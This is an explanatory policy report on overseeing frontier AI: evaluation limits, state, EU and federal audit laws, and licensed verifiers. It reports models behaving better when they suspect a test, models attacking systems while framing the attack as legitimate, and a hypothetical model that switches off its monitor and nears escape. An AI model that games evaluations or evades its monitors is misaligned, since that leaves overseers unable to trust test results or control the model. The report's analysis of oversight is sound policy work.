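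Monitoring models in real use has had mixed success at catching what tests miss. It exposed the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview, but only after people had begun using the model. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged one of the earlier Mythos 5 incidents, because the model's reasoning had presented the attack as legitimate.

### When the model behaves differently in a test

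Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently say that the models themselves had improved.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. The evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 96% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2%. The developer could report a fivefold improvement even though behaviour in real use had not changed.

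Making tests harder to recognise, the obvious remedy, has proved difficult. UK AISI once put an agent in an isolated environment and took steps to conceal the institute's involvement, but the agent still identified the institute and one of its staff. In the replay study, the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main results because the model recognised the simulation too often.

A standard could at least require evaluators to report the model's awareness of being tested beside every result, measured both from its reasoning and by asking it afterwards. That would warn readers but not give them the true rate. Discarding the runs in which the model stated a suspicion does not solve the problem, since it may have had unstated suspicions in the remaining runs.

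Evaluators could also put harmless opportunities to misbehave into a model's real work, much as a developer can plant faults in its engineers' normal reviews. The surroundings would then be real, which would make the test harder to recognize. But the July incident shows how much damage a test could do if it reaches real systems, so the evaluator would have to contain the consequences without making the containment obvious.

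Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. Models sometimes say this when it is false, as Mythos 5 did in July. OpenAI found such remarks in 0.76% of one model's real internal work. A developer should therefore not be able to dismiss a bad result just because the model thought nobody would get hurt.

### Why evaluators still rely on tests

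Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. But Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that test results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

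Evaluators argue for testing largely because the alternatives are poor. Without tests, outsiders would have to rely on the developer's arguments, its staff's opinions or evidence from accidents. Tests can also provide evidence against a developer's claims, as when UK AISI found frequent attacks by a model that OpenAI had just called its most aligned.

Bad test results are much stronger grounds for action than clean ones. In November 2025, UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by three Claude models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success. A model that attacks strangers in 60% of scenarios has a fault that needs fixing, even if the exact rate is wrong. A regulator could reasonably delay a release because of a bad result alone, but require further evidence, such as training records or monitored use, before relying on a clean one.

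## Laws that check developers against their own plans

All three US state laws on frontier AI require a large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. None of them lets a regulator hold back a model because it did badly on a test. Illinois also requires an outsider to check that the developer followed its plan. This is a compliance audit, whereas an adequacy assessment would judge whether the plan is good enough to keep risk acceptable. A legislature can order a compliance audit without knowing what good supervision looks like, because the developer supplies the standard, but this also lets the developer decide how hard the standard is to meet.

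### What Illinois requires in the plan

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed that threshold so far, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Only large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, need an audit. The act also covers developers based outside Illinois if people in the state can use their models.

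From 1 January 2028, a large developer's safety framework must describe how it approaches ten matters, which fall into seven groups:

- the national, international and industry standards it builds in
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards for models that reach them
- review of the risk assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
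- the security of unreleased weights, and the response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance, and the events that trigger an update of the framework
- catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, including models that circumvent oversight

The last item comes closest to supervision. It would apply if the company that developed the code-writing model used that model to write its own monitoring software. It also covers the kind of unreleased model behind most of OpenAI's July incident.

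The definition of catastrophic risk limits what the audit covers. It includes only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In that incident, the model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A grader that lets ordinary security flaws into customers' programs would usually fall outside the plan, so the audit would not cover it.

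### The audit and the report

The developer must retain an auditor every year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the audit's result.

The audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains the framework duty, so the auditor also checks the reports that developers publish with new models, the summaries of internal risk that they send to the state every three months, and their compliance with the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Checking compliance with the ban could be valuable because the auditor can compare the developer's public statements with the unredacted documents. A false statement made reasonably and in good faith does not break the ban.

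Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. The Act does not mention interviews or model tests, so an auditor who wanted to plant faults in the supervisor's work would have to argue that this was necessary. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are sensible for a document on cyber defences, but an auditor could hardly compare two logs of ten million entries without software.

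The report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework
- the audit staff, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
- the method, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
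- the lead auditor's signature

The Act sets no minimum length, depth or assurance level for the audit, so readers would have to use the description of the method to judge how far to trust a finding of substantial compliance.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The Act does exempt unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some of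 them, perhaps through a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

A large developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The emergency management agency can separately fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information in its registration. For the smallest companies subject to the audit, which have $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The penalties do not apply to an auditor who signs a careless report.

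### How a vague clause changes the result

Imagine that the developer of the code-writing model has three problems in one year. Its monitor was off for three weeks on one group of machines. Engineers closed a fifth of the alerts without reading them. In private tests, the monitor missed 40% of staged attempts at sabotage. What a compliance audit makes of these facts depends on how the developer worded its plan:

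| Clause in the plan | Monitor off for three weeks | Alerts closed unread | 40% of sabotage missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We monitor internal use as appropriate and may seek outside views." | No clear breach | No clear breach | No breach |
| "A monitor checks every internal run, and an engineer reads every alert within a day." | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| The same, and "the monitor catches at least 95% of staged sabotage in a quarterly test." | Breach | Breach | Breach |

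The supervision is equally bad in every row. The developer with the vague plan could get a clean report, while the developer with the most precise plan would have to publish three deviations and might be fined. Penalising companies for breaking their own promises therefore gives them a reason to promise little. Cooley, a law firm, warns clients that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, which gives them another reason.

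Vague clauses are already common. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that several developers' frameworks contain statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which nobody can meaningfully audit. A company could comply with that statement without ever consulting an outside expert.

An Illinois auditor could object to the first clause in two ways. The Act requires the framework to describe *how* the developer approaches each matter, and "as appropriate" arguably describes nothing, so the auditor could report a breach of the Act itself. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, and could mention the three-week gap in that assessment even if the developer broke no promise. However, DLA Piper observes that the Act does not define internal controls. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate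 Frontier AI* (2026) suggests they could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and procedures for escalating incidents. A developer could have all of these even if its monitor missed 40% of sabotage.

The developer can also change its plan during the year. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but it needs no one's approval. If it had promised to monitor every run and then found this too expensive, it could revise the plan to promise monitoring of only most runs. An auditor would have to check each gap in monitoring against the version of the plan in force that day.

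A state could give developers less reason to write vague plans by prescribing some of the wording. For instance, it could require every developer to state in its plan which runs a monitor covers and what share of staged attacks the monitor catches. Developers would still choose the numbers, but customers could compare them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants other states to go further and set substantive standards for an adequate framework.

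### California and New York without the audit

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, share the Illinois law's thresholds and most of its duties. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but Latham & Watkins points out that developers describe this commitment themselves and don't have to be audited.

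The attorneys general of these states would therefore have to learn of a broken promise in some other way, such as from a critical safety incident report or an employee. Incident reports are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's law protects employees who speak up, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. In the example above, nobody was hurt, so the three-week gap would probably stay secret unless an employee reported it.

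New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiation. Industry heavily influenced those talks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In Illinois, the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the audit, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. A developer will probably write one framework to satisfy all three states. If so, the Illinois audit will in effect check the developer's promises in the other two states, whose officials can read the published report.

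Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document instead of its own Act if the federal rules require audits that are at least as strict. No such federal requirement exists yet.

### Outside evaluators in the EU

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators mainly test the model, whereas the Illinois auditor examines the company.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Code, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the Code came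 out, but companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means.

A signatory must run its own tests on each model with systemic risk and also have adequately qualified independent evaluators test it. "Qualified" means they have expertise in the risk, the technical skill to test for it, and the ability to keep the information secure. The tests must cover loss of control, so an outside evaluator might examine whether the code-writing model tries to evade its monitor.

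The Code makes two exceptions. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call open for 20 working days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. That exception is realistic because the field has few evaluators, but a developer that offers poor terms could use it too. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer there that finds no auditor breaks the law.

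Signatories also assess, at least once a year, whether their own framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. The EU thus includes adequacy, which Illinois leaves out, but has the developer judge it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a related commitment, under which a company must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The assurance role resembles internal audit, and the company may give part of it to outsiders.

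The AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The amendment that delayed the high-risk rules did not affect these powers. In late August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set dealt with safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Each request was headed "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, doubts that the requests were simple to answer.

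The powers behind these letters are much stronger than those in Illinois. The AI Office can demand documents and, if they do not settle the matter, evaluate the model itself. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is less clear who counts as a qualified evaluator. The AI Office held a workshop on this and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

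### The White House accord

American developers will have outside auditors well before 2028 if they keep a promise they made on 29 September 2026. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed a one-page accord that day. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems.
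2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

The accord covers more of a developer's supervision than the Illinois Act does, because it explicitly includes training and is not limited to catastrophic harm. But "as intended" means as the company intended, so the third layer also checks a developer against its own plan. For example, a monitor that the company designed to review one run in ten would be operating as intended if it did so.

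Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, and that it does not specify who may act as an auditor, how auditors should test or whether anyone must publish the results. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan, each company will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording about the board committee is weaker. The companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement carried by Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The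 companies and the task force set no deadline for an auditor to finish any work.

The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before their standards exist. They could spend that month learning the company's systems, but they could also end up helping to write the standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns of the conflict of interest when a firm reviews controls it helped design, and calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from such rules, but they would address a real gap. Two signatories could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and outsiders might see neither report.

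| Scheme | What the outsider checks | Who must receive the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework, from 2028 | State and public, redacted | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Nothing compulsory | – | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing compulsory | – | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
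| EU AI Act and Code | The model's systemic risks, with exceptions | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | Whether controls work as the company intended | A committee of the company's board | None |

### What happened to New York City's hiring audits

An audit law can fail because few companies publish an audit. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects or favours people of each sex and ethnic group. The employer must post a summary online and notify applicants, but it can keep using the tool whatever the results. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

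Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, or 4.6%, and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because the duty applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly: the tool's output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor or overrule a person's conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters have the last word and post nothing. Visitors to the website cannot tell an exempt employer from one in breach, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

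The city did little to find out whether companies were complying. In a December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Applicants rarely know that a tool has ranked them, so enforcement that relies on their complaints will uncover few violations.

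The Illinois law gives companies much less room to exempt themselves because coverage depends on computing power and revenue rather than a company's judgement about its own recruiters. Large developers must also register from January 2027, and the state will publish the list, so anyone can see which developers' audits are missing. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Cooley cites as a precedent, likewise requires audits of a small number of named online platforms, and the first reports came out in late 2024.

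The more likely failure in Illinois is that every developer publishes a report but the reports contain little, because developers will decide what they have to comply with. New York's Local Law 144 is a warning here as well, since it also left the most important question to companies by letting employers decide whether the law applied to them.

### Whether there will be anyone to do the audits

The trade groups that opposed SB 315 called it premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on compliance, also expects few qualified auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires.

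The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers the objection weak. Developers and auditors have almost 18 months from the signing until the framework and audit duties begin, and demand for audits should produce auditors and methods. Auditors also only check whether a company followed its plan, which does not require agreement on what makes a model safe.

The second reply is better. Accountants have long examined whether organisations follow their stated procedures, under standards such as ISAE 3000. They could already establish whether a monitor ran on every day specified in the plan. They would need help to interpret the logs, which the Act allows by accepting auditors who contract with experts. Accountants and AI specialists have begun to combine their skills. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' institute AICPA and the AI certifier AIUC that pairs SOC 2,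 a common examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The offering is not designed for catastrophic risk, but a similar partnership could be.

Lead time is a weaker argument. New York City allowed about 19 months between adopting its law and enforcing it, slightly more than Illinois has allowed. Firms began selling bias audits in that time, so the mandate created a supply of auditors. But the city issued its final rules only three months before enforcement began, and those rules contained the narrow definition that let so many employers stay silent. Demand from companies that want easy audits may also create a supply of lenient auditors.

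Illinois has not made anyone responsible for preventing this. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any. It does not direct a state agency to write standards or approve auditors, whereas California's SB 813 would have created a system of licensed verifiers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Early guidance would be useful even if it covered only a few points, such as how many days of logs to test and how to treat a clause like "as appropriate". If it arrives in late 2027, developers will already have drafted their frameworks and signed contracts with their auditors.

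## Licensing the organisations that verify

The Illinois Act does not require any official to approve a developer's auditor. A legislature that wants such approval must decide who admits auditors, who can remove them, and who oversees the licensing body, which may itself be incompetent or biased. In a democracy, the chain of oversight usually ends with a government that voters can replace, and the main designs differ in how much of this work the government does itself.

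| Design | Who sets the standard for developers | Who admits the checkers | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct government testing | Legislature or agency | The agency, which hires its own staff | The agency |
| Government-licensed private verifiers | Government sets the goal, verifiers choose the methods | A licensing agency | The same agency |
| Overseer of auditors, as in US accounting | A separate standard-setter | The oversight board | The board, under a government regulator |
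| Accreditation under international standards | Standards bodies such as ISO and IEC | A national accreditation body | The same body |

### Four designs

A government tester does not have to please customers. UK AISI already tests frontier models, but it cannot approve or block their release. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes a stronger version from Representative Pramila Jayapal, in which the US government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Such an agency would have to compete with developers for staff. UK AISI's accident in July showed that government testers make mistakes, and if the agency were the only tester, nobody else might notice its errors.

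Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market of private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would write the detailed rules and compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcome. Fathom (2026) promotes a similar model, arguing that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can.

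The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies, after one of them, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts at Enron. The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects samples of finished audits and can fine or bar a firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, appoints its members and approves its budget. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI. In the audit of the code-writing model, an inspector from such a board could check whether the auditor really planted 299 faults and what it did after finding the thirteenth release.

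An overseer can also be captured by the firms it oversees. In 2018, US authorities charged former PCAOB staff and former partners of the accounting firm KPMG over leaks to KPMG about which of its audits the board would inspect. An AI board would therefore have to keep secret which audits it plans to inspect, and probably restrict its staff from moving to the firms they inspect.

Accreditation relies on international standards more than on a new agency. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibilities and assesses risks. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. A national accreditation body checks each certifier, and accreditation bodies in different countries review one another.

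A certificate of this kind covers management and does not show that any particular model or monitor is safe. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had one, but in 2026 it found that its models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association suggested at a panel that ISO and similar bodies could provide objective ways to document compliance (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). These bodies could supply a common format for records and audits, but somebody would still have to decide how many planted faults a supervisor may miss.

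Europe combines accreditation with state approval. Each EU country designates "notified bodies", private or public organisations that check certain products before sale, and tells the European Commission which ones it has chosen. The Commission can suspend a designation if the country fails to deal with an unfit body. Under the AI Act, notified bodies mainly examine some biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices. Providers of most other high-risk systems assess those systems themselves, and general-purpose models do not need a notified body's approval.

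### Who would need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed licensing design for frontier AI is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The bill applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and divides them by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

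| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, and the auditor needs no licence. An IVO, by contrast, assesses the adequacy of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and response to risks, including risks from models that only the developer's own staff use. If a monitor misses 40% of staged sabotage, an IVO can report that the monitoring is inadequate, however vaguely the developer worded its plan.

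Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argues that tying the duties to spending spares smaller companies needless paperwork (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But a company that spent $3 billion on an equally dangerous model would need only the compliance audit. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which may become a problem if better algorithms make dangerous models cheaper to train.

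### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

An IVO would judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. It does not prescribe a calculation, but the most direct one compares expected values:

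expected benefit > probability of catastrophe × harm

Suppose the code-writing model would bring $200 billion a year in benefits and has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, so the model passes. A safety engineer would probably find that alarming, since the US limit on the yearly chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor is a hundred times lower.

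The test also does not clearly require improvements that are well worth their cost. If another $1 billion of monitoring halved the risk, it would prevent $50 billion of expected harm a year, but the model already passes without it. British health and safety law, by contrast, requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and a similar rule would probably require the extra monitoring.

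An IVO would have trouble comparing the risks with the benefits, because nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe well and the developer would be the main source of information about the benefits. Many of those benefits would also go to customers and shareholders, while everyone would bear the risk. The bill requires the Under Secretary's office to write minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments within 180 days of enactment, and the Under Secretary could reduce these problems by making those requirements stricter.

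### What an applicant must show

An organisation that wants a licence has to submit a plan covering:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it will use
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them
- how its methods will keep up with changes in AI
- its subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone who will do the work

The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise. The government would so be able to examine the methods of a few verifiers closely instead of examining every model.

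Verifiers may find it hard to be independent of the whole industry. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as those involved. METR could hardly have analysed so much material without a capable model. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether an organisation that depends on a developer's models can qualify, and a strict rule might leave very few eligible applicants.

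### One finding, from report to emergency order

The developer would have to give its IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have less opportunity to negotiate the wording before officials saw it.

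Suppose the bill is law and the developer of the code-writing model is very large. Its IVO concludes that the monitor is inadequate because it misses 40% of staged sabotage. The IVO recommends a better monitor and, until that is ready, human review of the riskiest internal work.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO submits its report to the Under Secretary and the developer |
| 15 March | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do |
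| 22 March | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough |
| 31 March | The developer sends the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment |
| 1 September | The IVO submits its next regular report |

If the developer replies that it will replace the monitor next year, and the IVO calls this inadequate, the Under Secretary can order another assessment. But the July bill does not clearly empower the Under Secretary to make the developer replace the monitor. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for missing a deadline, refusing access or making a material misrepresentation to the government. It sets no fine for leaving the fault in place, so the developer's main penalty would be that customers could read about it.

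The government's strongest powers apply only when a catastrophe is imminent. Suppose the IVO finds on 10 May that a new version of the model has learned to switch off the monitor and could soon escape the developer's control. It must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, by 13 May. Because its earlier recommendations are no longer adequate, it must also send a supplementary report to the Under Secretary and the developer by 17 May. The developer has a week to respond to that report, and the IVO then has another week to judge the response.

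The Secretary can order the developer to suspend development, release or internal use of the model. If there is no time for a hearing, a provisional order can take effect at once and last up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. Disobeying an order can lead to a fine of up to $10 million a day, and to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

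Fathom welcomed the bill, but its priority for improvement was adding powers between publishing a criticism and shutting a model down, to push companies to fix known weaknesses early. For example, a monitor that misses 40% of sabotage needs repair long before disaster is imminent.

### Losing a licence

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on any of several grounds, including a misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan, loss of independence, obsolete methods and failure to carry out the verifier's duties.

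An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. It would have a defence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply. This defence gives IVOs a good reason to report problems. It may also lead them to recommend every precaution they can think of, to protect themselves if a model later proves unsafe, and developers would then have trouble telling which recommendations mattered.

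Revocation matters because the bill removes most other consequences for a careless verifier. If a model assessed by a licensed IVO caused a catastrophe, only injured people and the families of the dead could sue the IVO, and only for wilful misconduct. They would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

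The case for immunity is that a single catastrophe could cost far more than any verifier is worth. Few organisations would apply for a licence if each assessment might bankrupt them, and insurers would probably refuse to cover them. But the bill gives a merely careless verifier the same protection as one that did excellent work. A limit on damages might attract applicants while keeping them partly liable for careless work.

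### The bill's prospects

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December.

Trahan instead published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. According to Broadband Breakfast, the revision would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, giving them an option between criticism and shutdown. It would also preserve stronger state laws, whereas the July version would bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text was still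 unpublished on 29 November.

The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November. Their win may favour Trahan's stricter version. Two of the three speakers on the panel Keith describes did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year.

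The first assessments would come some time after enactment. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing very large developers would have a year from the date the office first licensed an IVO with room for clients. If the office used all its time, these developers could go at least 18 months without a licensed verifier.

### California's voluntary scheme

California already has legislation on verifiers, but it requires much less of developers. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills together in September. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors who have shown expertise in assessing risk as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

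The laws respond to a problem that had defeated earlier proposals. Legislators had removed audit requirements from several California bills, including SB 53. Business groups complained that AI auditors had no common standards, credentials or accountability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) concluded that the main obstacle was the absence of rules on who may perform audits, not a lack of interest in them.

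GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which carries the enacted text, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements and criteria for IVOs. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result.

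The law does not require developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), but they may do so to reassure customers or prepare for a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Each IVO reports yearly to the state on its own methods, funding and governance, but not on what it found at a developer. An IVO could discover that a monitor misses 40% of sabotage, and the state might never learn of it.

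An earlier version would have created a seven-member commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The enacted law drops the commission and instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more expertise but also gives the industry some influence over who may check it.

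### The November recommendations

In September, Newsom issued an executive order that told agencies to speed up both laws and brought in four experts to suggest stronger measures. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists them as Jason Goldman, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Hadfield, who helped invent the licensing idea.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes making verification compulsory for major developers. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, which the developer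 could challenge in court.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical skill. The experts also asked California to consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire their own.

Under California's design, the state would decide how safe a developer has to be. The FRONTIER Act leaves more of that judgement to each IVO, which has to weigh benefits against the risk of catastrophe. California's version would make it easier to compare different IVOs' conclusions and for voters to see whom to blame for a weak standard. But the state would have to write standards that the science may not yet support.

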